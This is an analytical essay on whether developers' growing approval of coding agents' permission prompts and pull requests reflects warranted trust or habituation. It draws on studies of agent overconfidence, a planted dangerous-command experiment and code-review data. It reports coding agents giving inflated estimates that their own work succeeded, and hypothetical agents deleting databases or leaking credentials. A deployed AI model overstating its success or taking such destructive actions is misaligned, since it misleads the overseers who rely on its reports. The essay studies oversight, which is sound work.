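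Users could safely review less if agents reliably warned of their own failures. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether they do, using 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files in real software projects. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in late 2025, attempted the tasks. After each attempt, a second agent running on the same model estimated the probability that the attempt had succeeded. The second agent could explore the code but not run the tests.

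The estimates were far too high. In the table, discrimination is again the chance that a success got a higher estimate than a failure. "Before" means the estimating agent saw only the task and the original code, "after" means it also reviewed the finished change, and "bug hunt" means it was told to look for faults in the change before estimating.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after | Discrimination: before | After | Bug hunt |
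|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished work seems to have made the estimates less informative. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and noted that it couldn't know the exact name of a browser setting. The estimate rose to 82% after a review of the tidy patch, but the patch failed. Estimates were less informative after review for all three models, but with 100 tasks the differences aren't statistically significant.

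Claude's doubts during the work were no more useful. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The estimate fell nearly as much on failures as on successes, so a user who stepped in whenever Claude became doubtful would have interrupted good runs about as often as bad ones.

The bug hunt gave the best calibration of the prompting methods. It reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, and it more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, it lowered every estimate by about the same amount, and statistically rescaling the ordinary estimates reduced the error much further, to 0.01. But a low calibration error does not mean the estimates identify which tasks failed, since predicting 35% for every task would give an error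 of zero.

A second opinion from another model didn't solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work started on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

These models are about a year old, and newer ones seem better calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in models up to mid-2026, especially Claude models. However, rising accuracy alone can produce this improvement. An agent that always reports 80% confidence is badly overconfident if it succeeds 30% of the time but perfectly calibrated if it succeeds 80% of the time, even though its self-assessment hasn't changed. Rising accuracy alone doesn't improve discrimination, which didn't improve noticeably on GAIA.

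The same researchers also found that faulty answer keys make agents look overconfident, because the benchmark marks some correct answers wrong. If SWE-bench Pro rejects some working patches, the true gap is smaller than the 34 to 55 percentage points Kaddour and colleagues measured, but test errors would have to be very common to explain the whole gap.

A different kind of confidence signal did little better. In October 2026, *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang) tested 17 measures of a model's uncertainty while it wrote short programs, such as the probabilities it assigned to each piece of text. The best measure for each model and benchmark reached a discrimination between 0.60 and 0.70, and no measure was best throughout. Rescaling made the probabilities more accurate on average, but they were little more informative than the overall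 pass rate. Telling the models to abstain when unsure didn't reliably make them hold back wrong answers. The study used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the ones behind leading coding agents, so the results may not apply to those agents. The models' internal states did differ between passing and failing programs, so better signals may exist.

For now, an agent's statement that its work is probably correct is a poor reason to skip checking it. Methods that turn confidence scores into formal guarantees can limit the average error, but they can't separate good work from bad if the scores don't.

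### Has autonomy grown in step with reliability?

The longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026. Over roughly the same months, success on hard tasks doubled inside Anthropic, and Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, brought a large jump in METR's time horizon. On this evidence, users let agents work longer on their own while agents were becoming more capable. But the study by Rabanser and colleagues, which also covers those months, found little improvement in consistency. If users were responding to what agents could do on a good run, their trust could have grown faster than agents' reliability.

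Anthropic believes models could handle more autonomy than users give them. As support, it contrasts Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with the longest Claude Code turns, at about 42 minutes, but acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. METR's explanation of its method suggests that the gap is much smaller than it looks, because agents typically work several times faster than people on tasks they complete. At five times human speed, a 42-minute turn would cover three and a half hours of human work. The agent also fails half the time on tasks at the five-hour horizon, and few users would accept that failure rate for work they don't plan to check.

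The typical turn lasts 45 seconds, far below any of these limits. Users may be holding back, or most requests may just be small.

The timing of the two trends can't show whether users' trust follows reliability. The rise in auto-approval comes from comparing users with different numbers of sessions, so it has no dates to match to model releases. Nobody has measured how reliable the agents were on the tasks these users delegated.

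A release that made an agent worse at one kind of task would be a better test. Users whose trust follows reliability should start checking that kind of work again, while users who no longer pay attention to the agent's work would keep approving it.

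## How much trust does a clean record justify?

Most developers judge a coding agent by what it has done for them. Someone who has run 750 sessions without a serious incident, such as a deleted database or a leaked password, has evidence that the agent is safe, but less than that many sessions seem to provide.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a serious incident in one session, and assume that it stays the same and that sessions are independent. The chance of n sessions in a row without an incident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows, and it reaches 5% when

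(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper confidence bound on the incident rate after n sessions with no incident, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

After 50 clean sessions, the upper bound on the incident rate is 6%. After 750, it is 0.4%, or one incident in every 250 sessions. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that. A developer who runs five sessions a day would need more than 16 years without an incident to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

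Surgeons have the same problem. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) looked at published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a patient dying or losing a limb because of an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper bound on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

Each clean session is evidence of safety, but even 750 of them are weak evidence that serious incidents are very rare. A record that long has a 93% chance of occurring if the agent causes a serious incident once in 10,000 sessions, and a 47% chance if it is ten times as dangerous and causes one in every 1,000. The record therefore favours the lower rate by only two to one. It gives similarly limited support to a reply that people who warn of rare disasters often hear, which Geer (2015) quotes from debates about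 computer security: "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now".

### Common errors and rare disasters

Users also start with some idea of how risky the agent is. Bayesian statistics combines this starting belief, called the prior, with the record. A common choice of prior for a rate is the Beta(a, b) distribution, which is equivalent to having already seen a incidents in a + b sessions. After n more sessions with k incidents, the expected chance of an incident in the next session is

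(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Users learn quickly about common errors. Suppose an agent misreads the request in about one session in five, and its user starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every error rate as equally likely. After 50 sessions and 10 such errors, the user's estimate is 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 33%. After 750 sessions and 150 errors, the estimate is 20%, with a range of 17% to 23%. If an update doubled the error rate, this user would probably notice within weeks.

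A clean record provides much less evidence about rare disasters. Suppose the same user thinks the agent destroys something important once in 10,000 sessions, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from 10,000 sessions of evidence, which is a Beta(1, 9,999) prior. After 750 clean sessions, the estimate has moved only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,750. A disaster in the next session would nearly double it. The user now has plenty of evidence about misread requests but is still relying almost entirely on their initial belief about disasters.

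The conclusion also depends on how firmly the user held the prior. Suppose two developers both start by estimating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but one gives that estimate the weight of 1,000 sessions and the other the weight of 100. After the same 750 clean sessions, the first developer's estimate falls to 1 in 1,750 and the second's to 1 in 8,500. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the prior can matter, using the example of a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. A prior centred on the older agent's known risk of 0.15% gives 0.11%.

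Winkler and colleagues also argue that decisions about the next case should use the expected probability, because an upper bound chosen for caution can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder came out below 2% with the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, and about 5% with the expected rate, which drew on expert opinion as well as the record.

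### What weakens the record

The bound of 0.4% relies on assumptions that rarely hold for coding agents. Each row of this table breaks one of them for the user with 750 clean sessions:

| Circumstance | Sessions that count | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 750 | 0.4% |
| The user would notice only one incident in five | 150 | 2% |
| Damage takes 90 days to come to light | 300 | 1% |
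| Only 50 of the sessions touched a database | 50 for database work | 6% |
| The vendor replaced the model 150 sessions ago | 150 | 2% |

Unreviewed actions provide little evidence because the user may not know what happened. An agent can delete an old branch or copy a credential without anyone noticing for months. The 90-day row is based on five sessions a day, so 450 of the 750 sessions are too recent for any damage to have been noticed.

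Close review can also make an agent's record look better than its behavior. If the user rejected two destructive commands, no damage occurred, but both commands are evidence against the agent. A record that counts only damage reflects the reliability of the agent and its reviewer together, so it no longer applies once the user stops reviewing the agent's work.

As users come to trust an agent, they also tend to give it riskier work, such as handling a production database. Hundreds of sessions of writing tests are little evidence of how it will handle that work. Repeating a task within a project adds less evidence than it seems to, since running the same build script 300 times mostly shows that the script is safe.

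Discarding the whole record after a model update is probably too strict, because the new model may resemble the old one and much of the surrounding product stays the same. Counting each of the 600 older sessions as half would give a bound of about 0.7%, but the record can't be used to check whether half is the right weight. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) take the strict view in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, which develops job tests that let candidates use an AI model. After any change of model, they require a new estimate of what the model can do alone.

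These problems compound. If a user would notice one incident in five and has seen none in 50 database sessions, the upper bound on the incident rate for database work is nearly 30%.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A small risk can still be worth checking if the loss would be large. Reviewing an action pays when

p × L × c > r

p is the chance that this particular action is harmful, L is the loss if a harmful action runs, c is the chance that the reviewer would catch it, and r is the cost of the review. The following figures are invented, with the developer's time valued at $100 an hour.

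| | Test run | Production database command |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss (L) | $200 | $50,000 |
| Chance of catching it (c) | 50% | 50% |
| Expected saving | $0.001 | $25 |
| Cost of review (r) | $0.28 for 10 seconds | $8.33 for five minutes |

Reviewing the test run costs nearly 300 times what it saves, but reviewing the database command saves three times what it costs. Anthropic similarly recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production themselves, even with auto mode as the default.

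The chance of catching the harm matters as much as the size of the loss. A five-minute review of the database command costs more than it saves if it catches less than 17% of harmful commands. In that case, it would make sense to try a more careful review or a different reviewer before giving up on review. A ten-second glance that catches 10% is still worthwhile because it saves $5 for 28 cents, but the five-minute review saves another $20 for another $8.

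Suppose a developer receives 1,000 requests, 980 like the test run and 20 like the database command. On these figures, the sensible policy is to approve the 980 unread and study the 20. The expected number of harmful actions is about 0.03, so the developer will usually reject only a few actions that are harmless but unwanted. Even very good reviewing could therefore produce the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports. Knowing which requests users rejected, and how long they looked at the others, would be more informative.

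Even if p never changed, a careful user would have reason to review less over time. An early review can reveal, for example, that the agent is careless with file paths, and that knowledge can improve hundreds of later decisions. By session 700, the user learns almost nothing from reviewing one more harmless command, so the review is worthwhile only if the harm it might prevent justifies the effort.

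### More willing to approve, or less able to tell

A reviewer who catches fewer dangerous commands than before may have become more willing to approve commands, or worse at telling dangerous ones from safe ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, measures the two separately.

In this theory, each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger. Dangerous requests give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reviewer rejects a request when the impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average dangerous request and the average harmless one, measured in standard deviations. If the impressions from both kinds follow normal curves of equal width,

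d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the catch rate, F is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The threshold's distance above the average harmless request is −z(F).

Suppose a reviewer of 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, starts by catching 80% of harmful requests and rejecting 2% of harmless ones. Later the catch rate falls to 50%. This could happen in two ways:

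| Reviewer | d′ | Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.9 | 2.05 | 8 | 200 | 97.92% |
| More willing to approve | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5 | 19 | 99.76% |
| Less able to tell | 2.05 | 2.05 | 5 | 200 | 97.95% |

The catch rate has fallen equally for both reviewers, but only the one who became more willing to approve rejects fewer harmless requests. The reviewer who can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones approves requests at almost the same rate as at the start, so a company that monitored approval rates would miss the decline.

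A higher threshold can be the right response to a safer agent. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, combine signal detection with the costs and benefits of each outcome. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where β = ((1 − p)/p) × (K/L)

and K is the cost of rejecting a harmless action. With d′ at 2.9, one harmful request in 1,000, a $5 cost for a needless rejection and a $5,000 loss from a harmful action, the best threshold catches about 93% of harmful requests. If the agent improves and only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the best threshold catches about 74%. The reviewer now misses a larger share, but the expected number of harmful actions that get through 10,000 requests falls from 0.74 to 0.26. A falling catch rate is therefore no proof of carelessness. Peh and colleagues similarly treat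 calibrated trust as a threshold that fits the stakes.

When danger is rare, people require more evidence before reporting it, whether or not the stakes justify doing so. In visual search tasks such as looking for weapons in simulated baggage, making the targets rarer has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that earlier research consistently attributes this mainly to people requiring more evidence, with little loss in their ability to tell targets from other items. In several studies, this shift was larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, or appeared only then. Developers get similar feedback whenever they approve a command and nothing goes wrong.

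Reviewers can lose sensitivity for reasons other than fatigue. A polished explanation could make a dangerous command look safe even to a rested reviewer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) raises this possibility for AI models that review other models' recommendations.

A catch rate alone doesn't show whether people have become worse at recognizing problems (lower sensitivity) or less willing to report them (a stricter criterion). Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this criticism of research on vigilance, where people monitor a display for rare events and miss more of them as time passes. Researchers have often assumed that sensitivity falls, but many of their tasks produce so few false alarms that a stricter criterion would look the same. Permission prompts have the same problem because users reject so few of them. Anthropic's own experiment with planted dangerous commands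 reports catch rates but not how often users rejected harmless commands.

### What calibrated trust and habituation predict

Better evidence would come from situations in which calibrated trust and habituation should lead to different behaviour:

| Situation | Calibrated trust | Habituation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests of different risk | Users approve test runs quickly and still read production commands closely | Users read all similar-looking prompts less, whatever the risk |
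| A new model | Users check more until it has a record, and keep checking tasks it does badly | Users keep approving as before |
| A planted dangerous command | Users still catch most severe ones, though they may miss more minor ones if the agent has become safer | Users catch fewer, including severe ones, the more prompts they have seen |

Redesigning the prompt is another way to test whether a user is calibrated or habituated. If the agent and the task stay the same, new colours or wording give a calibrated user no reason to read more closely, but they might lead a habituated user to pay attention again for a while.

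All of these tests require a measure of the agent's reliability on the task. Users who keep approving after an update may have stopped paying attention, or they may have read that the new model is safer. It is also reasonable for users to check one kind of task less if the agent has improved at it.

### Inattention as a rational economy

A user who skims prompts may also be saving attention for better uses. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that people who ignore security advice are often right to do so, because following it is a bigger burden than the harm it prevents. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses 10 hours, following advice to prevent it has to take each user less than about one second a day to save time overall.

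Herley's most extreme example is the browser warning about a website's certificate, which is used to verify the site's identity. As far as Herley could determine, virtually all of these warnings were false alarms, and there was no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. Security experts had based their arguments on the worst case, while users were responding to what usually happened.

The same calculation works for permission prompts, which Anthropic says require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Reading 100 prompts a day for five seconds each takes about 30 hours over a working year, or $3,000 at $100 an hour. If careful reading would prevent half the harm, it is worth the cost only when the agent would otherwise do more than $6,000 of damage a year. That much damage is plausible if the user has access to production systems, but not on a student's hobby project. Even with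 that access, reading only the riskiest few prompts would keep most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that people overseeing coding agents have limited attention, so attention spent on routine approvals is not available for dangerous ones.

Economists have built a general theory on this idea. In *Rational Inattention* (2021), Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt review models in which people choose what to find out before they act, so as to maximize

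expected payoff − λ × information

where λ is the cost of attention and information is the expected reduction in uncertainty. In one example, an employer decides whether to hire applicants who are either somewhat better or somewhat worse than the alternative. At the cost of attention used there, the employer hires everyone without reading an application once about nine applicants in ten are good. Approving unread requests can be optimal for the same reason, though the loss from a deleted database is much more lopsided than the loss from a slightly disappointing hire, and higher stakes justify more attention.

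Rational inattention therefore resembles calibrated trust in the first two rows of the table. Attention should rise with the stakes and return when a new model makes the user less certain. Planted commands are harder to interpret because the user has to read the prompt to discover that the stakes are high, and a rational user may already have decided that prompts that look like the previous 50 aren't worth reading. An experiment could separate the explanations by announcing that the next task involves customer data, or by paying people for each dangerous command they catch. Users who had decided that close reading wasn't worthwhile should then read more closely, while habituated users should change less.

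Maćkowiak and colleagues think the theory fits repeated decisions best, and permission prompts are repeated decisions. But the theory allows people to start with wrong beliefs, which direct their attention to the wrong places. This is a serious problem for rare disasters, because a user who underestimates them will see hundreds of clean sessions and find little reason to look harder. Sundaresan (2022), in *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence*, models people who rationally ignore sufficiently unlikely events, and finds that when such an event happens, it leaves them more uncertain than before.

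The amount of attention that is rational for a user can be too little to protect other people. *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events* presents a model in which people accept much larger losses from much less likely events, and prepare even less when they don't bear the full loss. Herley found that US banks absorbed nearly all losses from online fraud, so their customers had little financial reason to be careful. A developer who approves commands on an employer's database is in a similar position, because checking less carefully saves the developer five minutes but puts the employer's data at risk.

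## Is the rise in approval habituation?

Part of the rise in approval is almost certainly habituation. People respond less to almost any signal that keeps repeating, and a busy user may see dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. The size of that part is much less clear, because a user with good reason to trust an agent would also read fewer prompts.

Habituation can explain why users approve prompts without reading them. Annoyance or convenience explains better than habituation does why users turn prompts off, since that takes a deliberate change of settings. However, users who have stopped reading prompts lose little by turning them off.

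Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for a problem that could have several causes, each with a different remedy. A tired user needs rest, while a habituated user may need a prompt that looks different. A complacent user, who watches a machine less because it usually works, may start watching again after it fails. In a separate engineering article, Anthropic states that users pay less attention to each approval as they see more of them, but the figure it gives, a 93% approval rate, doesn't measure attention. Research on other kinds of warnings has measured attention directly.

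### Repeated warnings, rare targets and reliable machines

Brain scans show that habituation starts quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues repeatedly showed people computer security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling as they saw it again. The second viewing gave them no new evidence about the danger, so learning is a poor explanation for the drop. Warnings that varied in appearance held attention better.

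Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied longer periods in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week and found that attention to warnings declined, but recovered at least partly between one day and the next. They also ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on mobile devices. Participants heeded the warnings less as the weeks went on, though the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. The field experiment is the closest precedent for coding agents, and it suggests that overnight recovery doesn't cancel out habituation.

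People also miss dangers, such as weapons in simulated baggage, because the dangers are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Harmful commands are probably rarer than that, so users might miss many of them even if each prompt felt new.

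*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on how people monitor machines. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for the operator's attention. Both experts and beginners showed it, and simple practice didn't remove it. A developer who answers an agent's prompts while working on something else is in the same position, and even hundreds of sessions may not prevent complacency.

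A slower problem is loss of skill. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in, which she called an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to agents. A developer who no longer writes shell commands may eventually struggle to recognize a bad one, and redesigning the permission prompt wouldn't restore that skill. The paper's case is plausible, but it includes no measurements of how well developers judge permission prompts over time.

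### The planted command

Anthropic reported a direct test in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran if they did.

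Testers rejected the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic approval check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
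| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If people and the check had both reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, together they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the check alone.

The human catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed flat, though it would probably have fallen too if the commands planted later had been subtler.

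This is the result that habituation predicts, since a user with calibrated trust should still stop a clearly dangerous command after 50 harmless ones.

However, testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session. If their catch rate had stayed at 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline during the session therefore accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses. Some testers may have already been habituated by their ordinary work. Others may not have expected anything dangerous, or may not have cared.

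The testers had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and a bad command would have no consequences for them. They were paid to finish a coding task, so reading each prompt may not have been worth their time, which would be rational inattention rather than habituation. They could have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, but they didn't know that their approvals mattered. Developers working on their own production systems probably catch more than 13.6%, though we can't tell from the experiment how much more.

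It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. The announcement describes them as professional testers, while the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them developers. A tester who couldn't understand the command would have approved it for a different reason from one who didn't look at it.

#### Was the position random?

The drop from 17% to 5% is good evidence of habituation only if the same kinds of people saw the planted command early and late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If the command appeared after a certain amount of time, fast clickers would have seen more prompts by then than careful readers. Those who had seen 50 or more prompts would then mostly be people who had never read them closely.

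A change in which testers see the command could produce the whole decline. Suppose careful testers catch 40% of dangerous commands at any point in a session and fast clickers catch 2%. If careful testers make up 40% of those who see the command early but only 8% of those who see it late, the catch rate falls from 17% early to 5% late, although nobody's attention has changed. These shares are invented. To rule out this explanation, the vendor would have had to randomly assign the command's position for each tester before the session and keep testers who quit early from distorting the comparison.

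The account doesn't give the testers' false-alarm rate, so the decline could reflect either greater willingness to approve or a weaker ability to recognize danger. It also omits the automatic check's false-alarm rate in the experiment. Without that rate, the check's catch rate is hard to interpret, because a check that blocked everything would have caught 100%.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. But the gap is so large that moderate bias wouldn't reverse the ranking. Even if developers caught four times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would catch 54%. The claim relevant to habituation is the decline within sessions, which depends on the part of the design that Anthropic describes least.

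### When people expect danger

People do much better when they know that some of the commands are attacks. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across 409,000 decisions, players missed about a third of the threats, but only 11.7% of the blatantly destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk.

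About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. The comparison with the tester experiment is rough, because the commands differed and the players may have known more about security, as many probably came from the technology forum Hacker News. Still, it suggests that many technically minded people can recognize an obviously dangerous command if they read it, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for the 86% that the testers missed.

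Players also rejected many harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes old build files, 45% of the time. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Some of the players' success therefore came from general suspicion, which makes sense when a third of commands are attacks but would make a coding agent almost unusable in ordinary work.

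The contrast between the game and the experiment fits research on rare targets. It also partly fits calibrated trust, since people should be more suspicious where danger is common. But it is little evidence about habituation. Players missed more threats towards the end of a run, but a run averaged only about ten decisions, and Wauters points out that players may also have rushed as time ran out.

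### Reviewers of agents' pull requests

A session lasts hours at most, while the rise in approval among Claude Code users happened over hundreds of sessions. The best evidence on that longer timescale comes from code review, in which developers check another developer's or an agent's proposed set of changes, called a pull request, before a project accepts it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The study covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025, in public projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from other users) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Most of the pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor.

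Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten groups by experience. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the earliest group to 42.4% in the latest, and formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The increase in approvals was smaller between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

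The study follows the same people over time, so selection is a much smaller problem than in Anthropic's comparison of users with different numbers of sessions. Individual reviewers approved more as they gained experience.

Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer inline comments (comments on particular lines of code) per review, down from 1.01 to 0.79. The median time from a pull request's creation to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time before the reviewer started reading. The researchers think requests waited longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time reading them, though they didn't measure reading time.

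#### The case for habituation

Yu and colleagues favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation. They argue that reviewers with calibrated trust would approve more often but inspect the code just as thoroughly. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments (a correlation of −0.56). Comments fell by 0.48 per review among reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points, and hardly changed among those whose approval rate stayed about the same.

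The decline in comments is weaker evidence of habituation than it seems. GitHub reviewers can approve a pull request, ask for changes or simply comment, and they have less reason to comment on code they approve. If approvals had no inline comments at all, the increase in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would alone reduce comments from 1.01 to 0.81 per review. That would account for nearly the entire decline, even if reviewers read just as carefully as before. Some approvals do include comments, so this is the most the shift could explain.

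A careful reviewer can inspect code less closely as evidence of the agent's reliability builds up, and still have calibrated trust. Better code also contains fewer faults to comment on.

Even the rise in approval is ambiguous, because better first drafts could also cause it. If a pull request gets two rounds of comments before the reviewer approves it, one of its three reviews is an approval. A better first draft might need only one round of comments, which would raise the approval rate from 33% to 50% even though the reviewer accepts the same pull request in both cases.

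All of these objections depend on whether the agents' code improved, and the study did not measure code quality. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that all four agents received updates during 2025. The median size of the pull requests stayed flat, but a short change can be difficult or badly written. A count of bugs later traced to approved pull requests would help. If approved code became buggier as reviewers gained experience, that would be strong evidence that their trust had risen more than the agents' reliability. Reviewers may well have been right to relax if the code became less buggy while they approved more of it.

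#### Two comparisons that pull apart

The researchers made two comparisons to find out what had changed. The first looked at people who reviewed more than one agent. Their approval rose by 9.4 percentage points for Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Devin. It fell by 10.3 points for Cursor, but that figure comes from only ten reviewers. Three agents would be unlikely to improve by nearly the same amount, so the similar rises suggest that the reviewers changed.

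The other comparison used pull requests written by people in the same projects. Approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Approval of people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, and to 22.2% in July, when there were few reviews. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, approval of human code should have risen too.

The two comparisons therefore point in different directions. One suggests a change in reviewers that applies to any agent, and the other limits the change to agents. Here is how each explanation handles them:

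| Finding | Habituation | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Similar rises for three agents | Expected if agents' pull requests all feel alike | Expected if all three agents improved |
| No rise for human pull requests | Unexpected, unless people habituate to agents' code separately | Expected if agents improved and people didn't |

Habituation to agents' code as a category could explain the rise, and so could an improvement shared by the agents. A shared improvement is quite plausible, since the underlying models were getting better across the industry and some of these products can run on the same models. Habituation to code review in general doesn't fit, because these reviewers presumably had plenty of practice with human pull requests too.

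Another weakness of the comparison with human code is that developers may have handed more of the routine changes to agents and kept the difficult ones. That would make agents' pull requests easier to approve and human ones harder, even if neither the reviewers nor the agents had changed. It would also explain why approval of human pull requests fell, which habituation doesn't. Only 26 reviewers had enough data on agents in both periods to measure how each one changed, so the published trends describe the whole group.

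Yu and colleagues also tried to separate experience from calendar time. If better agents fully explained the rise in approval, it should follow the date of a review, but if habituation explained it, it should follow the number of reviews a person had done. They fitted a model to each of 343 reviewers. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with date for only 46%, which favours an explanation based on something that builds up within each reviewer. But experience and date increase together, and the typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews, so each model had little data for separating their effects. Experience can also make reviewers better at judging agents' code, so the effect could be learning rather than habituation.

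Reviewers were not approving everything by reflex. Even in the most experienced group, 58% of reviews didn't approve the pull request, while Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. The study shows that people become more accepting of agents' work over time, but it is weaker evidence that they have stopped looking at it.

### What developers say about their own checking

Developers say they read some requests more closely than others. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of survey respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Root access gives an agent full control of the machine, and 56.1% said they would never grant it. If these answers are accurate, developers are more careful with riskier requests, as calibrated trust predicts.

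In the same survey, one in three respondents had become less careful over time. These results are compatible, because a user could skim familiar requests and still study the dangerous ones. But this works only if the user notices which requests are dangerous, and someone who is skimming has a second or less to do so. The testers who approved clearly dangerous commands may also have believed they read risky requests carefully.

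One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing at all. The cause was the deadline, not habituation or trust, and the developer might go back to careful reading the next day. Another interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, which is how someone with calibrated trust should respond to new evidence.

Wu and colleagues found less sign of such caution among the 203 developers they surveyed. Developers did distinguish between risks, but the share who often approved an action without close review still ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and outside services.

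The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other respondents did. Calibrated trust would lead to closer review when the stakes are higher. Perhaps these developers work in more tightly controlled environments, where a bad command can do less damage, but the survey can't establish that.

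Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't review the agents' work more closely or use extra safeguards. This is also evidence against calibrated trust, but it is weaker, because the survey didn't measure how reliable each developer's agent was. Someone who has found an agent reliable has reason both to give it more autonomy and to review it less.

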